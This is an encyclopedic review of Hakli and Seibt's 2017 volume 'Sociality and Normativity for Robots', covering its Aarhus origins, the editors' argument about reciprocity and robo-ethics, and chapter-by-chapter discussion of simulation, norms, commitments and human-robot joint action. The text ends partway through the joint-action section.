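# Sociality and Normativity for Robots (2017), edited by Raul Hakli and Johanna Seibt

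## How the book came about and what its editors argued, 2012 to 2017

In *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017), Raul Hakli and Johanna Seibt collect eleven studies by philosophers, psychologists and roboticists. The studies examine a new kind of encounter, in which people deal with robots much as they deal with one another. The contributors ask whether a robot can be a social agent that follows norms and acts jointly with a human, or can only simulate one. Springer published the volume in mid-2017 as number nine in Studies in the Philosophy of Sociality, a series edited by the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela.

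A social robot is designed to engage people in the kinds of interaction they have with one another. An early example was Kismet, which the American roboticist Cynthia Breazeal programmed to behave so that people would treat it like a small child or a pet. NAO, a small humanoid common in laboratories when the book took shape, returns people's greetings and can also greet them first. Hakli and Seibt mention elderly care, language tutoring and autism therapy among the uses designers intended.

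In the book's title, "sociality" means whatever makes an agent or an interaction social, and the contributors disagree about what that is. Philosophers have traditionally tied social interaction to reciprocity, the requirement that all partners have the relevant mental capacities. Normativity concerns what agents ought to do, including rules, obligations and commitments. Two people who agree to meet for coffee predict each other's movements, but they also owe it to each other to turn up. If a vending machine keeps the coin, it has malfunctioned rather than broken a promise. Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what groups, institutions, norms and joint actions are. An affordance, a term from psychology, is a possibility for action that an object, place or agent offers. A chair affords sitting, for example, and another person affords conversation.

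### From a research group to a book

The book grew out of research at Aarhus University in Denmark. Marco Nørskov had promoted the philosophy of social robotics in the philosophy department there since 2008, and Hakli and Seibt credit him with drawing them and their colleagues into the field. From 2012 to 2015, the Velux Foundation funded a project called "Social Robotics and Human Self-Understanding", and a group named PENSOR (Philosophical Enquiries in Social Robotics) worked at Aarhus over the same years. According to Seibt's glossary entry *Robophilosophy*, the group had ten core members and six affiliates, trained in fields ranging from logic to anthropology and robotics. Seibt coined the word "robophilosophy" in 2013 in response to the roboticist Veruggio's 2004 call for a "robo-ethics".

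The group held the first Robo-Philosophy conference from 20 to 23 August 2014, with 46 talks. Hiroshi Ishiguro, the Japanese builder of lifelike androids, gave a keynote lecture. The psychologist Peter Kahn described experiments on whether people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for harm and whether adults will keep a robot's secret. The organisers suggested in the conference programme, Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy* (2014), that once machines can also take part in social life, philosophers may need to stop defining their subject as the study of the human condition and perhaps turn it into a general theory of interactions. They expected the talks to return to three questions: whether any human capacities cannot be simulated, whether interactions between people and machines require new concepts, and whether humans should want social robots at all. The 2017 book is mostly about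 the first two.

Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov published the proceedings as *Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations* (2014). Many of the book's chapters began there as short papers. The contents list for *Robophilosophy 2014* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes at least one author of every chapter after the introduction. Mark Bickhard's paper kept its title and grew from five pages to about twenty-five. Other papers gained an author. For example, Elisabeth Pacherie, a philosopher of action, joined three roboticists for the chapter on joint action.

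In the printed table of contents, Seibt's chapter on simulated social interaction comes first after the introduction. The next four chapters, by Bickhard, by David Eck and Alex Levine, by Jedediah Allen and Hande Ilgaz, and by Víctor Fernández Castro, discuss what sociality is and how people acquire it. Four chapters on practical competences follow. Felix Lindner and Carola Eschenbach write on moving among people, Pacherie and the roboticists on joint action, Alessandro Salice and John Michael on commitments, and Johannes Brandl and Frank Esken on understanding norms. The last two chapters are Antonio Carnevale's on healthcare robots and Hans Bernhard Schmid's on the word "robot".

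Hakli co-wrote the introduction but has no chapter, and the book contains no counterpart to "Social Robots and Social Interaction", the ten-page paper Hakli presented in 2014. According to the publication list at PhilPeople, Hakli is a specialist in social ontology at the University of Helsinki who worked for years in Tuomela's research group on topics such as how members of a group plan and reason as a "we". Seibt, a professor at Aarhus, works on process ontology, the view that the world consists fundamentally of processes rather than things, according to TU Wien DIGHUM's profile *Johanna Seibt*. She also founded the university's research unit for robophilosophy.

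### The forecast and the argument from reciprocity

Hakli and Seibt open by reporting a prediction that by 2020 social robots will "influence every aspect of work and home", and add that its accuracy remains to be seen. The quoted words come from a 2013 industry document. SPARC, a partnership between the European Commission and the robotics community, included an updated version of that document in its *Strategic Research Agenda for Robotics in Europe 2014-2020* (2014). The sentence in the agenda is about robotics technology in general and refers to "the coming decade"; 2020 is only the year in which the agenda's planning period ends.

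Social robots have not spread nearly that far. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, put 2024 sales of consumer service robots at close to 20.1 million in its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). Of these, 97 percent were for domestic tasks. The IFR recorded only 536 robots for care at home. It classes "social interaction robots" as consumer robots, so recorded sales of social robots for the home that year could not have exceeded the remaining 3 percent, about 600,000 machines of all sorts. For 2025, LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives IFR figures of almost 34.2 million consumer robots, again mainly domestic, and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. Most uses of humanoids were then specialised and often needed a human operator. The IFR surveys a different sample of suppliers each year and strongly discourages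 comparing the totals. In 2026 it still did not expect humanoids to reach private households on a mass scale in the near or medium term.

The sales figures weaken the editors' case for urgency. Their conceptual argument does not depend on them, because one robot that really was a social partner would be enough to raise the problem. People have always shaped each other's actions through ideas, rules, incentives and physical surroundings, Hakli and Seibt write, but until now only another human agent could elicit a social response. A driver may plead with a car, of course, but the car does nothing in return, whereas NAO greets back. The social robot is therefore the first manufactured thing that affords social interaction, "or so it appears". From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

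1. Research in human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies how people and robots deal with each other, shows that people are quite willing to accept social robots as social partners.
2. On the traditional conception, an interaction is social only if every partner has the capacities of a human subject: consciousness, rationality, free will, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and normative agency (being able to act on norms and bind oneself by them).
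3. Present robots do not have these capacities.
4. So what happens between people and robots contradicts the idea that sociality rests on reciprocity, and philosophers need to rework their concepts.

The editors do not state the third step, though the conflict they describe depends on it. They also think the fourth step matters a great deal, because the same picture of the human subject underlies Western accounts of moral standing, political authority and human rights. Seibt calls the traditional capacities a "package deal" and imagines robots that have some of them without the others, for instance agents that follow norms and wield great economic power but have no freedom.

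The problem is inferring what an interaction is from how people behave. Someone who says good morning to a robot shows a habit of greeting and perhaps the skill of the robot's designer. Breazeal said her goal for Kismet was to make it believable, and that it didn't need to be realistic. People will behave socially toward a believable robot whether or not sociality requires reciprocity.

What people believe while they do it also matters. Suppose a woman confides in a robot because she thinks it feels something for her. She is wrong about the robot, but she counts the exchange as social because she thinks it is mutual, which is what the tradition requires. The tradition has more trouble with a man who knows that the robot feels and intends nothing but still counts the exchange as social. Hakli raised this second case in an abstract in *Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations*, where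 he wrote that if people see their activities with robots as social without attributing to the robots all the capacities that philosophers demand, those demands may need reconsidering. The evidence the editors mention does not clearly separate the two cases, and some of it points to the first. Seibt reports that people even attribute moral standing to robots, and in her chapter she cites research in which children called them "mechanical yet with feelings".

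Even the clear-headed man would not settle the matter, because it depends on what a theory of social interaction is for. Some theories, as Hakli noted in the same abstract, require the partners to be jointly committed in ways that create obligations. If such a theory is meant to capture the everyday concept, then widespread everyday use counts against it. If it is meant to identify the interactions in which partners can owe each other something, the way people talk about robots doesn't refute it, just as calling a whale a fish doesn't refute zoology. Hakli presented the mismatch between theory and everyday use as a tension that philosophers can understand in different ways, depending on their method. For Seibt, human reactions to robots are counterevidence to the tradition "given that" they are sincere. She cites Hakli's paper for the warning that nobody can simply relax the requirements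 for sociality without upsetting many of the inferences tied to the concept, such as the one from "we agreed" to "you owe it to me".

People's readiness to treat robots socially shows that many interactions look social even though the partners have different social capacities, but it does not show that social interaction can do without reciprocity. These are called asymmetric interactions, and Hakli and Seibt have good reason to say that researchers lack the vocabulary to describe them. People had such interactions with babies and dogs long before robots existed. A game of peekaboo looks social, for example, although the baby has few of the capacities traditionally required for social interaction. The editors might have done better to start with such examples, because their case for a theory of asymmetric interaction would then not depend on how people feel about machines.

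### Why "robo-ethics is not enough"

Hakli and Seibt write in the preface that the book's main aim is to demonstrate that "robo-ethics is not enough". Much of robo-ethics, the applied ethics of robots, deals with whether robots should do particular jobs, such as looking after old people. To answer that, an ethicist needs to describe what happens between the robot and the person in its care. The editors think this interaction fits neither the categories for using a machine nor those for dealing with a person.

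In her chapter, Seibt gives the example of the Danish Ethical Council, which in 2010 judged interactions with care robots "too undignified for a human to enter into" and called the robots "totally inadequate surrogate products". Seibt objects that such a verdict may rest on subjective impressions of what a robot is. She cites evidence that in some therapy and care, including for autism and dementia, people benefit more from a robot than from human contact. Whether the robots are inadequate is partly a factual question, so the council needed evidence for that claim. The evidence Seibt cites does not refute the council's judgment about dignity, however, because people can benefit from an undignified arrangement.

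The editors do not settle how strictly description has to come before ethical assessment. In the preface they say that adequate ethical assessments are possible only "in tandem with" the descriptive work, while in the introduction they suggest that philosophers may have to take up the conceptual issues before the ethical ones. The first position is easier to defend, because care homes that are offered robots cannot wait for a finished ontology. Seibt and Nørskov took the first position in their welcome to the next conference, in Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy 2016 / TRANSOR 2016*, writing that decisions about what robots should do cannot wait until we know what they can do.

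The editors call the wider enterprise robophilosophy and define it as "philosophy of, for, and by social robotics". Philosophy *of* social robotics examines what it means for society and culture that people now interact with a new type of agent. Philosophy *for* social robotics supplies concepts that help researchers describe human-robot interactions and help engineers program robots. Seibt asks, for instance, what a robot would have to be able to do before anyone could say that it provides care or teaches. Philosophy *by* social robotics uses robots in experiments. A philosopher might build different ethical theories into robots to see which leads to decisions that fit people's moral intuitions, or vary a robot's design to test rival accounts of how people understand other minds.

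Hakli and Seibt place their own volume mainly under "for". They thought that analytic philosophers had yet to join the field, especially social ontologists, who study joint action and commitment. Other philosophers were already working in it. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, both philosophers of technology, had published books in 2012 on the moral status of machines, drawing largely on the continental tradition. Seibt credits them with connecting the ethics of robots to that tradition's critique of the modern idea of the subject. Others, such as John Sullins, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, had worked on robo-ethics or on machine ethics, the study of how a machine could itself make moral decisions. The editors say that their contributors take up these conceptual tasks "for the first time", which is a little strong. In a footnote they acknowledge a 2015 collection by Catrin Misselhorn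 on collective agency in natural and artificial systems, but say that their own project concentrates on robots, which share physical space with people, unlike agents on a screen.

The editors thought no comprehensive theory of human sociality existed yet, so they gave the contributors a list of questions without a theory for answering them. They asked whether robots can be social in the same sense as human beings, or how far they can simulate human sociality, whether robots can enter into normative relationships with people or with each other, and whether they could become members of human societies.

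## The 2017 chapters on whether a robot can be social

### Seibt's case against treating robots as fiction

Breazeal described a sociable robot as one that people deal with "as if it were a person" and in time come to treat as a friend. Seibt spends the first part of her chapter arguing that the editors' problem can't be avoided by reading this "as if" as pretence. On that reading, nobody would have to decide whether the robot is a social partner, and philosophers could leave their concept of sociality unchanged.

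Seibt begins by comparing what people do with objects and with each other. A child who loops a string around a branch and says she has tied up her horse is playing make-believe with a stick, which does nothing in return. In what Seibt calls a fictional interaction, both sides behave in ways that fit a script, as when someone bows to a "king" and he waves them into the "court". The partner need not know about the script. A doctor who gives a hypochondriac a placebo and watches him feel better has interacted with him as if he were in pain. Handing over a receipt is different from both, because by social convention the slip of paper counts as proof of payment. Seibt finds that Breazeal's statements about her robots all describe make-believe or fictional interaction, and that a robot's movement doesn't count as a social act in any of them.

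Seibt argues that nobody can treat a robot merely as if it were a person, because the word "person" ascribes a status. "Horse" is a description, so a stick can be a little like a horse. But anyone who calls something a person takes on commitments towards it, just as anyone who says "I promise" makes a promise. Commitments are "bivalent", meaning that people either make them or do not. Someone who says "what I will say now is a bit like a promise" has made no promise, not even a weak one. Anyone who takes on the commitments towards a robot is therefore treating it as a person.

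Plays are no exception. When Romeo promises Juliet to come back the next night, the character makes the promise, and the actor commits himself only to playing Romeo. But descriptive words can easily be used in "as if" sentences. A father can treat his baby as if she already understood every word, since understanding comes in degrees.

A defender of the theatre view could accept most of this. Suppose a woman tells her robot, as a joke, that she promises to be home by six. The defender will say that she has made no commitment, as one would expect if she is pretending. To rule this out, Seibt needs the further premise, which she gives in her glossary entry, that performing a social action is part of what makes it real. Among people that is often true. Someone who promises with crossed fingers has still promised, because the other person relies on what she heard. But NAO doesn't rely on anything,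 so it is hard to see why going through the motions with it should bind anybody. Seibt's argument shows that no social relation can be both fictional and slightly binding, but it doesn't show that people who talk to robots aren't pretending.

Seibt's own proposal keeps the "as if" but moves it from the human to the robot. The robot simulates a social action towards the person, rather than the person playfully pretending to perform one towards the robot. She thinks this changes the ethics too, because critics who accuse social robots of drawing people into inauthentic relationships have usually taken the "as if" to mean pretence.

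### Five ways to simulate a greeting

Seibt still has to describe what the robot is doing without assuming from the outset that it has beliefs and intentions, which she calls the "soft problem" in the ontology of social robotics. Roboticists write that their machines perceive, recognise and experience things, mostly because they lack other words. In the lecture on Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?* (2024), Seibt insists that a robot does not see. She also thinks it is wrong to describe everything a robot does as "as if" behaviour, because robots literally have some social capacities.

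Seibt defines a simulation as a similarity between two processes, here one in a human and one in a robot. She distinguishes five kinds by how close the similarity is. A robot *functionally replicates* a human process if its own process matches it in every part that matters to how it works. *Imitating*, *mimicking*, *displaying* and *approximating* are successively coarser matches. In the lecture, Seibt grades Kismet's greeting on this scale for the sake of argument. Kismet has a good voice, so its "hello" mimics a human one. It recognises so little that it only displays recognition, and its smile is worse still. Sophia, a later humanoid robot, is better at recognising people but has a poorer voice. With these terms, an observer can describe how the two robots' greetings differ.

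Seibt then applies the five kinds of simulation to whole interactions. She assumes that any type of interaction is defined by several processes, which may be physical, behavioural, emotional or intentional. A partner can carry out each process fully or simulate it in one of the five ways, which makes six modes.

For example, a greeting might have just two defining processes, recognising the other and saying hello. Each process has six modes, so each partner has 6 × 6 = 36 possible profiles. Any profile can be paired with any of the other partner's, which gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 possible pairings. Both partners carry out both processes fully in only one of these. If one partner is a human who carries out both fully, 36 pairings remain, and 35 of them are asymmetric.

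In general, an interaction with n defining processes has 6ⁿ possible profiles for each partner. Each partner has a table with 6ⁿ rows, one for every profile, and n columns, one for every process. Seibt combines the two tables into a (6ⁿ × n) × (6ⁿ × n) matrix and calls it the "simulatory expansion" of the interaction. A greeting with four defining processes already has 1,679,616 pairings of profiles, most of which no robot will ever exemplify. Listing them lets researchers look for patterns. They might ask whether a robot that merely displays one part of an interaction has to do better at another, or which combinations work in a classroom.

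Theorists can disagree about which pairings deserve to be called social. A philosopher who insists on reciprocity will accept only the pairing in which both partners do everything fully, while a linguist who cares mainly about the timing of turns might accept hundreds. Seibt does not choose between them. Both can mark their requirements on the same matrix, and both then have to say whether they demand more of a robot than of a baby or a dog, and why. She concludes that theorists should stop dividing interactions into social and non-social ones and treat sociality as a matter of degree.

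However, the matrix does not put interactions on a single scale. Kismet is better at saying hello and Sophia is better at recognising people, but the matrix does not determine which of them greets more socially. Ranking them requires deciding how much each process matters, and theorists of sociality disagree about that. Seibt has given them a useful common notation, but it does not settle their disagreement.

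### Bickhard on having a stake in the world

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, argues that present robots cannot be social. Like Seibt, he holds that the world consists of processes. His argument starts with processes that have to keep themselves going.

Bickhard thinks that norms first arise in systems that help to keep themselves far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state into which things settle when nothing flows in or out. A candle flame is such a system. Unlike a rock, it can't last in a sealed box, because it needs a flow of wax and oxygen. It helps to maintain that flow, since its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air. A bacterium can also adjust how it maintains itself to its circumstances. It keeps swimming in the same direction when the sugar around it increases and changes direction when the sugar runs low. The flame's heating and the bacterium's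 swimming can succeed or fail by a standard that doesn't depend on an observer, because if they fail, the system ceases to exist.

Bickhard then turns to representation in *Social Ontology as Convention*, describing a frog that is ready to flick its tongue and eat. If a student has tossed a pebble in place of a fly, the flick brings no food, and the frog's anticipation was false. The frog can discover this itself by acting. Bickhard thinks the usual theories cannot explain such a discovery, because they treat a representation as a code, a state of the brain that corresponds to something outside. In Morse code three dots stand for S, but only for someone who already knows about dots and letters. A creature that had only codes would have to step outside itself to check whether they matched the world.

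In social life, other agents are anticipating too. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have a coordination problem, because several outcomes would suit them both and they need to arrive at the same one. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as, roughly, a regularity of behaviour that solves such a problem. Bickhard objects that regularities don't create obligations. If a man counts on his neighbour taking her usual walk and she stays at home, his plans may be spoiled, but she has let him down only if they had a convention of meeting on the way.

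The standard remedy is to require that each of them believe they are taking a walk together, believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. Nobody has all these beliefs, and toddlers and pets, with whom people do have social relationships, certainly don't. Bickhard proposes instead that each partner's readiness to act presupposes the other's, without either having to think it through. He calls the resulting shared understanding a situation convention.

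Such conventions break down constantly, and someone has to want to repair them. According to Hakli and Seibt's summary of the chapter, robots fall short here because an agent needs "a stake in the world" to establish and mend social relations, and only systems that can cease to exist have such a stake. Contemporary robots have none, so they simulate social behaviour without being social.

Recharging its own battery would not be enough to give a robot a stake. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its power runs low, but if it fails to get there it only stops, and it can run again a year later, whereas an animal that fails to eat breaks down. To satisfy Bickhard, a robot would itself have to be a far-from-equilibrium system, with an architecture from which norms could emerge as they do in organisms. He leaves open that someone might build one, and nothing in his argument requires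 it to look human or have a human mind.

Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, have a similar starting point but require less of a robot. They take up the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo's suggestion that an artefact might not need a metabolism if it could acquire habits, and with them a way of life. Bickhard could reply that losing its habits does not harm a machine.

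In *Ontology of Simulation*, by Bickhard and Levine, a page of abstracts from the 2014 conference, Bickhard himself raises the most natural objection. Simulating the running of a program is running the program, so a good enough simulation of sociality should also be sociality. He answers that distinguishing the two helps us see where simulated sociality might fall short, especially in how relationships develop and acquire a history, and think more clearly about the ethics. These are good reasons to care about the difference, but they don't show that it exists. That has to follow from the argument about stakes, which depends on the disputable premise that only a system that maintains itself can have interests. The premise is plausible for present machines, since nothing happens to a chess program when it loses.

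Seibt could include Bickhard's demand in her matrix by making having something at stake one of the defining processes of an interaction, and present robots would then score low on it. But she could not accept that lacking a stake cancels everything else. The two views disagree even about a robot passing people in a corridor. In *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing*, Seibt (2023) counts keeping a proper distance as a basic form of social coordination that robots fully carry out rather than merely simulate. Bickhard treats passing on the right as a convention, and a robot shows only the regularity if getting past makes no difference to it. Seibt's description is more useful to someone designing the corridor. But if the robot blocks the way and a nurse feels let down by it, Bickhard can explain why her complaint should go to the manufacturer.

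### Individuals, relations and how children learn

Seibt and Bickhard both ask what each partner has to be like for an interaction to be social. As Hakli and Seibt report, David Eck and Alex Levine question the "priority of individuality", the assumption that there must be individual subjects before there can be social relations between them. This assumption rules out robots from the start, because they are not subjects. Eck and Levine argue that it leads to confusion, because a relation needs at least two different individuals, but theorists define the social relation so that the differences between them are irrelevant.

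In the 2014 abstracts, Levine had pointed out that the word "prior" can mean several things. The claim that language is prior to thought could mean that thought is impossible without language, or that language came earlier in evolution, in history or in the life of a child. Writing is about 6,000 years old and universal literacy about 100, and both have changed what individual minds are like. A baby born now has been surrounded by language since conception, so in one sense it was never pre-linguistic. Levine thinks the same holds for individuals and society.

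Eck and Levine look for a better account in enactivism, particularly in the work of the philosopher Hanne De Jaegher. Enactivism treats cognition as something living creatures do in dealing with their surroundings. Zebrowski and McGraw explain De Jaegher's view with the example of two people who try to pass each other in a hallway and keep stepping to the same side. Neither intends this, and the interaction keeps itself going. They also describe an experiment in which Reed and colleagues had people move a handle to bring a mark onto a target, either alone or with their handles linked. The partners in linked pairs pushed against each other, and many thought the other person was in the way, but the linked pairs were still faster, so their interaction had an effect that neither partner had planned.

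None of this yet allows a robot to count as social. De Jaegher and colleagues count an interaction as social only as long as the participants remain autonomous, and in enactivism an autonomous system is one whose precarious processes sustain one another. That is close to Bickhard's requirement. Eck and Levine object that such accounts neglect first-person experience and the history that makes someone the person they are. They call the result "hollow collectivism" and want researchers to include qualitative data, such as people's own reports of their experience. The objection is fair, but if a theory of sociality has to include what an interaction is like for the participants, a robot with no first-person experience is again a problem.

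Jedediah Allen and Hande Ilgaz approach this question through over-imitation in small children. A child who is shown how to open a new box will often copy everything the adult did, including a tap on the lid that plainly had nothing to do with opening it. Psychologists disagree about why children do this. One could take it as a sign of a special capacity of the human mind, which a robot would then need as well.

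According to Hakli and Seibt, Allen and Ilgaz brought a different explanation to this debate in an empirical study. On the interactivist view, which they share with Bickhard, a child represents an object by what she can do with it. But she learns this with another person present, whom she can watch, copy and take turns with. She learns about the box and the adult together, so the tap on the lid becomes part of what one does with this box, and the box becomes for her a "cultural artifact". Children also get better at using other people in this way, and so learn how to learn from others, which Allen and Ilgaz call social meta-learning.

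If social learning needs only a certain organisation of processes, a robot with the same organisation could learn socially. Research on children can make that condition more credible by showing that an explanation without special mental capacities fits what children do. It cannot show that anyone knows how to build such a robot, or that the robot would care, as children seem to, about doing things the way others do them.

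### Care and the human form of life

The last two chapters are instead about what people would have to change if robots lived among them. Antonio Carnevale writes about robots in healthcare. People who think that care must rest on love or solidarity can only regret the arrival of "carebots", and Hakli and Seibt describe the resulting dilemma as a choice between healthcare without care and healthcare without technology. Carnevale avoids this dilemma by redefining care. In his view, to care is to set values and freely choose to pursue them, which people do when they take responsibility. A hospital that introduces a lifting robot thoughtfully and answers for what happens would then be caring for its patients through the robot. He calls this approach to policy "I Tech Care".

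This works as advice to hospitals and ministries. But on this account, the people who choose the robot do the caring, and the robot need not be social at all. The account also won't satisfy a patient who minds that nobody sits with her, because she may well agree that the hospital has acted responsibly and still miss being cared for.

Hans Bernhard Schmid asks whether robots could share the human life-form, both in the biological sense and in Ludwig Wittgenstein's. For Wittgenstein, a form of life is the whole web of practices that gives people's words and actions their meaning. Schmid draws on Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920), from which the word "robot" comes, to attack several of the oppositions that sceptics about robots rely on.

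One is the opposition between routine work, which machines can do, and talking and reasoning together, which they supposedly can't. Schmid draws on a distinction that the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch introduced. People can perform a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a military salute, with the same movements every time, so someone could get it right by copying the movements without understanding them. A *polymorphic* action takes different forms in different situations, and only someone who knows the society can tell which form is called for. For example, a wave across the street is enough to greet a friend on most days, but not at her mother's funeral. Sceptics conclude that robots can perform only mimeomorphic actions. Schmid replies that it is by no means clear that robots cannot simulate polymorphic ones too. This doesn't answer Bickhard's objection, since a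 robot could choose the right greeting at the funeral and have no stake in the friendship.

Schmid also uses Čapek's play to question the opposition between natural life and mechanical artefacts. The play's robots are made in a factory from an artificial substitute for living matter, rather than from metal, so they are both manufactured and, in some sense, alive. At the end, with humanity all but extinct, two of them fall in love, and the last man sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. Schmid concludes from this ending that people's idea of life is bound up with what they value in a life, so calling something a life-form is partly a value judgement. Čapek could leave open what robots would need in order to share the human form of life, but Schmid warns that people who are actually building robots cannot just wait to find out.

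## The 2017 chapters on norms, commitments and joint action

### What it takes to understand a norm

Sharing a form of life involves following its rules, but a machine can conform to a rule without understanding it. A self-driving car that stops at every red light does what the law requires. Brandl and Esken (2017), in *The problem of understanding social norms*, ask what a robot would need beyond such conformity before anyone could say that it understands a norm. In their view, this decides whether the robot is a social agent. As Hakli and Seibt summarise the chapter, social behaviour has three stages:

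1. An agent conforms to a regularity because the dominant members of its group enforce it. Chimpanzees, for example, have something like rules for the treatment of infants, and an individual keeps to them out of self-interest.
2. An agent follows a rule because others expect it to. Three-year-olds show this level of understanding when they protest against a violation.
3. An agent follows a rule because the rule itself applies to every case of its kind.

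A driver who stops at red lights because other people expect it has no reason to wait at one on an empty road at night, but a driver who stops because the rule applies whenever the light is red still has one. Brandl and Esken hold that only the second driver understands the rule as a norm, and they reserve full social agency for agents with this kind of understanding. They see no evidence that robots have it, so they advise against calling robots social agents, even if some show simpler kinds of social behaviour.

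The self-driving car also waits on the empty road, but it does so because its designers made it. The reason an agent waits matters, so we can't judge by behaviour alone. Present robots may not even reach the first stage. Enforcement works on chimpanzees because they have something to lose, while on Bickhard's view robots have nothing at stake.

However, the standard is so high that a three-year-old doesn't meet it either. Brandl and Esken can accept this, since children grow into full agency. But if a robot did follow rules because people expected it to, it would be odd to call the child social and not the robot.

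Brandl and Esken also reject the argument that a basic sensitivity to norms requires no mindreading, so animals may have it too. Mindreading means predicting or explaining what others do by representing their beliefs, intentions and emotions. Brandl and Esken draw on the philosopher John Searle's view that a banknote is money only because people collectively accept it as money, and on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's explanation of human cooperation by a capacity to share goals and intentions. If norms also exist only because a group accepts them, an agent with no idea of what others accept can learn the behaviour but not the norm.

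### Coordinating without reading minds

Víctor Fernández Castro thinks mindreading matters much less. He defends an approach called mindshaping, which the philosopher Matteo Mameli developed. On this view, people become predictable to one another because they get each other to follow shared norms, which they are biologically predisposed to learn and teach. A driver can predict that a stranger on a side road will give way without considering what the stranger believes, because both learned the same rules. As Uwe Peters describes the dispute, the philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki even hold that people ascribe beliefs and desires to each other mainly to shape behaviour, and that mindreading derives from this.

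According to Hakli and Seibt, one of Fernández Castro's arguments is that mindshaping covers more cases than mindreading, because it explains both how people predict each other and how they cooperate without predicting anything. Two people who have learned to keep right on the stairs, for example, can pass each other without predicting what the other will do. The argument is convincing for routine encounters, but people seem to use mindreading when the shared rules stop working. If the stranger on the side road is looking at his phone, the driver will brake because she thinks he hasn't seen her.

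A defender of mindreading may also object that nobody can see an action as rational without ascribing beliefs to the agent. Fernández Castro answers that an observer only has to see the action's goal and that the action is the best means to it in the circumstances. Someone watching a man walk round a puddle can do that. Actions that follow social norms are harder to predict this way, because norms often require something inefficient, such as walking to the back of a queue. An observer who knows only the man's goal and the obstacles in his way would expect him to go straight to the counter. To predict that he will join the queue, she has to know the norm, and on Brandl and Esken's view that involves knowing something about other minds.

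Fernández Castro names three uses for mindshaping in robotics. It offers a testable model to developmental robotics, in which researchers build theories of child development into robots. It may clarify how social intelligence relates to general intelligence, and it may affect the design of companion robots. Designers who start from mindreading will try to build a robot that works out what people believe and want. If they start from mindshaping, they will want it to learn local customs and accept correction. In a care home, such a robot would learn to knock before entering without working out how each resident feels about privacy.

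A companion robot might in turn shape the people it lives with, for instance by getting a child used to taking turns. Someone would then have to decide which norms it teaches. In *Mindshaping and AI*, Dorsch (2025) considers a robot that aligns its behaviour with changing social norms and learns to regulate itself by them. Dorsch thinks it could meet the criteria for moral and legal personhood, and worries that it would itself need care.

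Felix Lindner and Carola Eschenbach describe a robot that respects norms of shared space by computing regions. An affordance space is the region that an agent needs in order to use an affordance. Lindner had explained the idea in a talk, *Considered Robot Behaviour in Social Space* (2012), with the example of a robot that blocks a doorway. The robot is in the wrong place because it takes away a possibility for action that other people have. Roboticists often worked with personal space, which the anthropologist Edward Hall had divided into intimate (up to 45 centimetres), personal (up to 120) and social (up to 360) zones. But if nobody is near the doorway, the robot is in no one's personal space and isn't disturbing any activity, and the owner of the building may have made no rule about doorways.

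To avoid this, the robot has to compare the doorway with the people who might use it. In Lindner's example, a person 1.80 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide fits through an opening 2 metres high and 65 centimetres wide. The robot must consider other agents' abilities as well as its own, since many people can climb stairs that most robots cannot. An agent blocks an affordance if it stands in the space needed to use the affordance but does not intend to use it. Lindner calls an affordance vulnerable if using another one would block it.

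Suppose a robot has to switch on a light beside the door. It first works out where it can stand to reach the switch. In some of these spots it would block people walking through the door, so it picks one of the others. If there are no others, it needs some way of weighing switching on the light against keeping the doorway clear. In the 2017 chapter, Lindner and Eschenbach use the philosophical notion of a practical reason for such choices. In the talk, Lindner also sketched a museum guide that plans its route to violate as few spatial norms as possible and can ask permission or signal to people on the way.

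Hakli and Seibt stress that this framework involves no reading or representation of minds. That is true of the doorway example, but the 2012 talk also included a modest form of mindreading, in which a robot may infer that a person might intend to press a switch because she is standing where she could press it. Lindner also pointed out that an action can be badly timed even when the place is fine, as when someone telephones a friend during her favourite film. A robot could not learn from a map of the room that she loves the film.

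### Stacking blocks with a robot

Working with people requires much more than keeping out of their way. In a joint action, two or more agents coordinate their actions to reach a shared goal. Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues (2017), in *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action*, examine a case in which a human and a robot sit face to face and build a tower by stacking four numbered blocks in order and putting a pyramid on top. Each can reach only some of the blocks and one of two pyramids. They can pick things up, put them on the stack or take them off, hand them over, and hold the stack steady for each other. The stack may collapse, or one partner may drop a block, do nothing or use the wrong block.

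The chapter begins with an agent acting alone. Roboticists commonly build a robot's control system in three layers, because planning is slow and the robot also has to react quickly. Pacherie had independently divided human intentions into three levels, and Clodic and colleagues noticed that the two schemes match. They then asked what each layer has to do once there is a partner. Applied to the tower, their answer looks like this:

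| Robot's layer | Pacherie's level of intention | Stacking alone | Stacking with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Distal: what to do, and by what plan | Plans the order of the blocks | Represents the joint goal, its own part of the plan and the points where the human's part meets it |
| Execution control | Proximal: fitting the plan to the here and now | Reaches for block 3 once block 2 is in place | Predicts what both partners will do and how this affects the tower |
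| Functional | Motor: the fine details of movement | Controls its arm and grip | Adjusts its grip to the human's pull while handing over a block |

The match gives philosophers and engineers a common vocabulary, but it doesn't establish that robots have intentions. Any agent that has to plan ahead and also react in a fraction of a second might need this kind of division of labour. Clodic and colleagues cite a philosophical account on which an intention is a plan the agent commits itself to, and a planning layer may produce a plan without anything that counts as commitment.

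Acting with a partner brings three kinds of uncertainty, which Clodic and colleagues take from earlier work by Michael and Pacherie. *Motivational* uncertainty concerns whether the other shares the goal and will keep sharing it. The robot can't be sure that the human won't lose interest halfway. *Instrumental* uncertainty concerns the plan. Even if both want the tower, they may not know who should add the pyramid, or when. *Common ground* uncertainty concerns what both know that they both know. The human may see block 3 behind the stack but not know whether the robot can see it.

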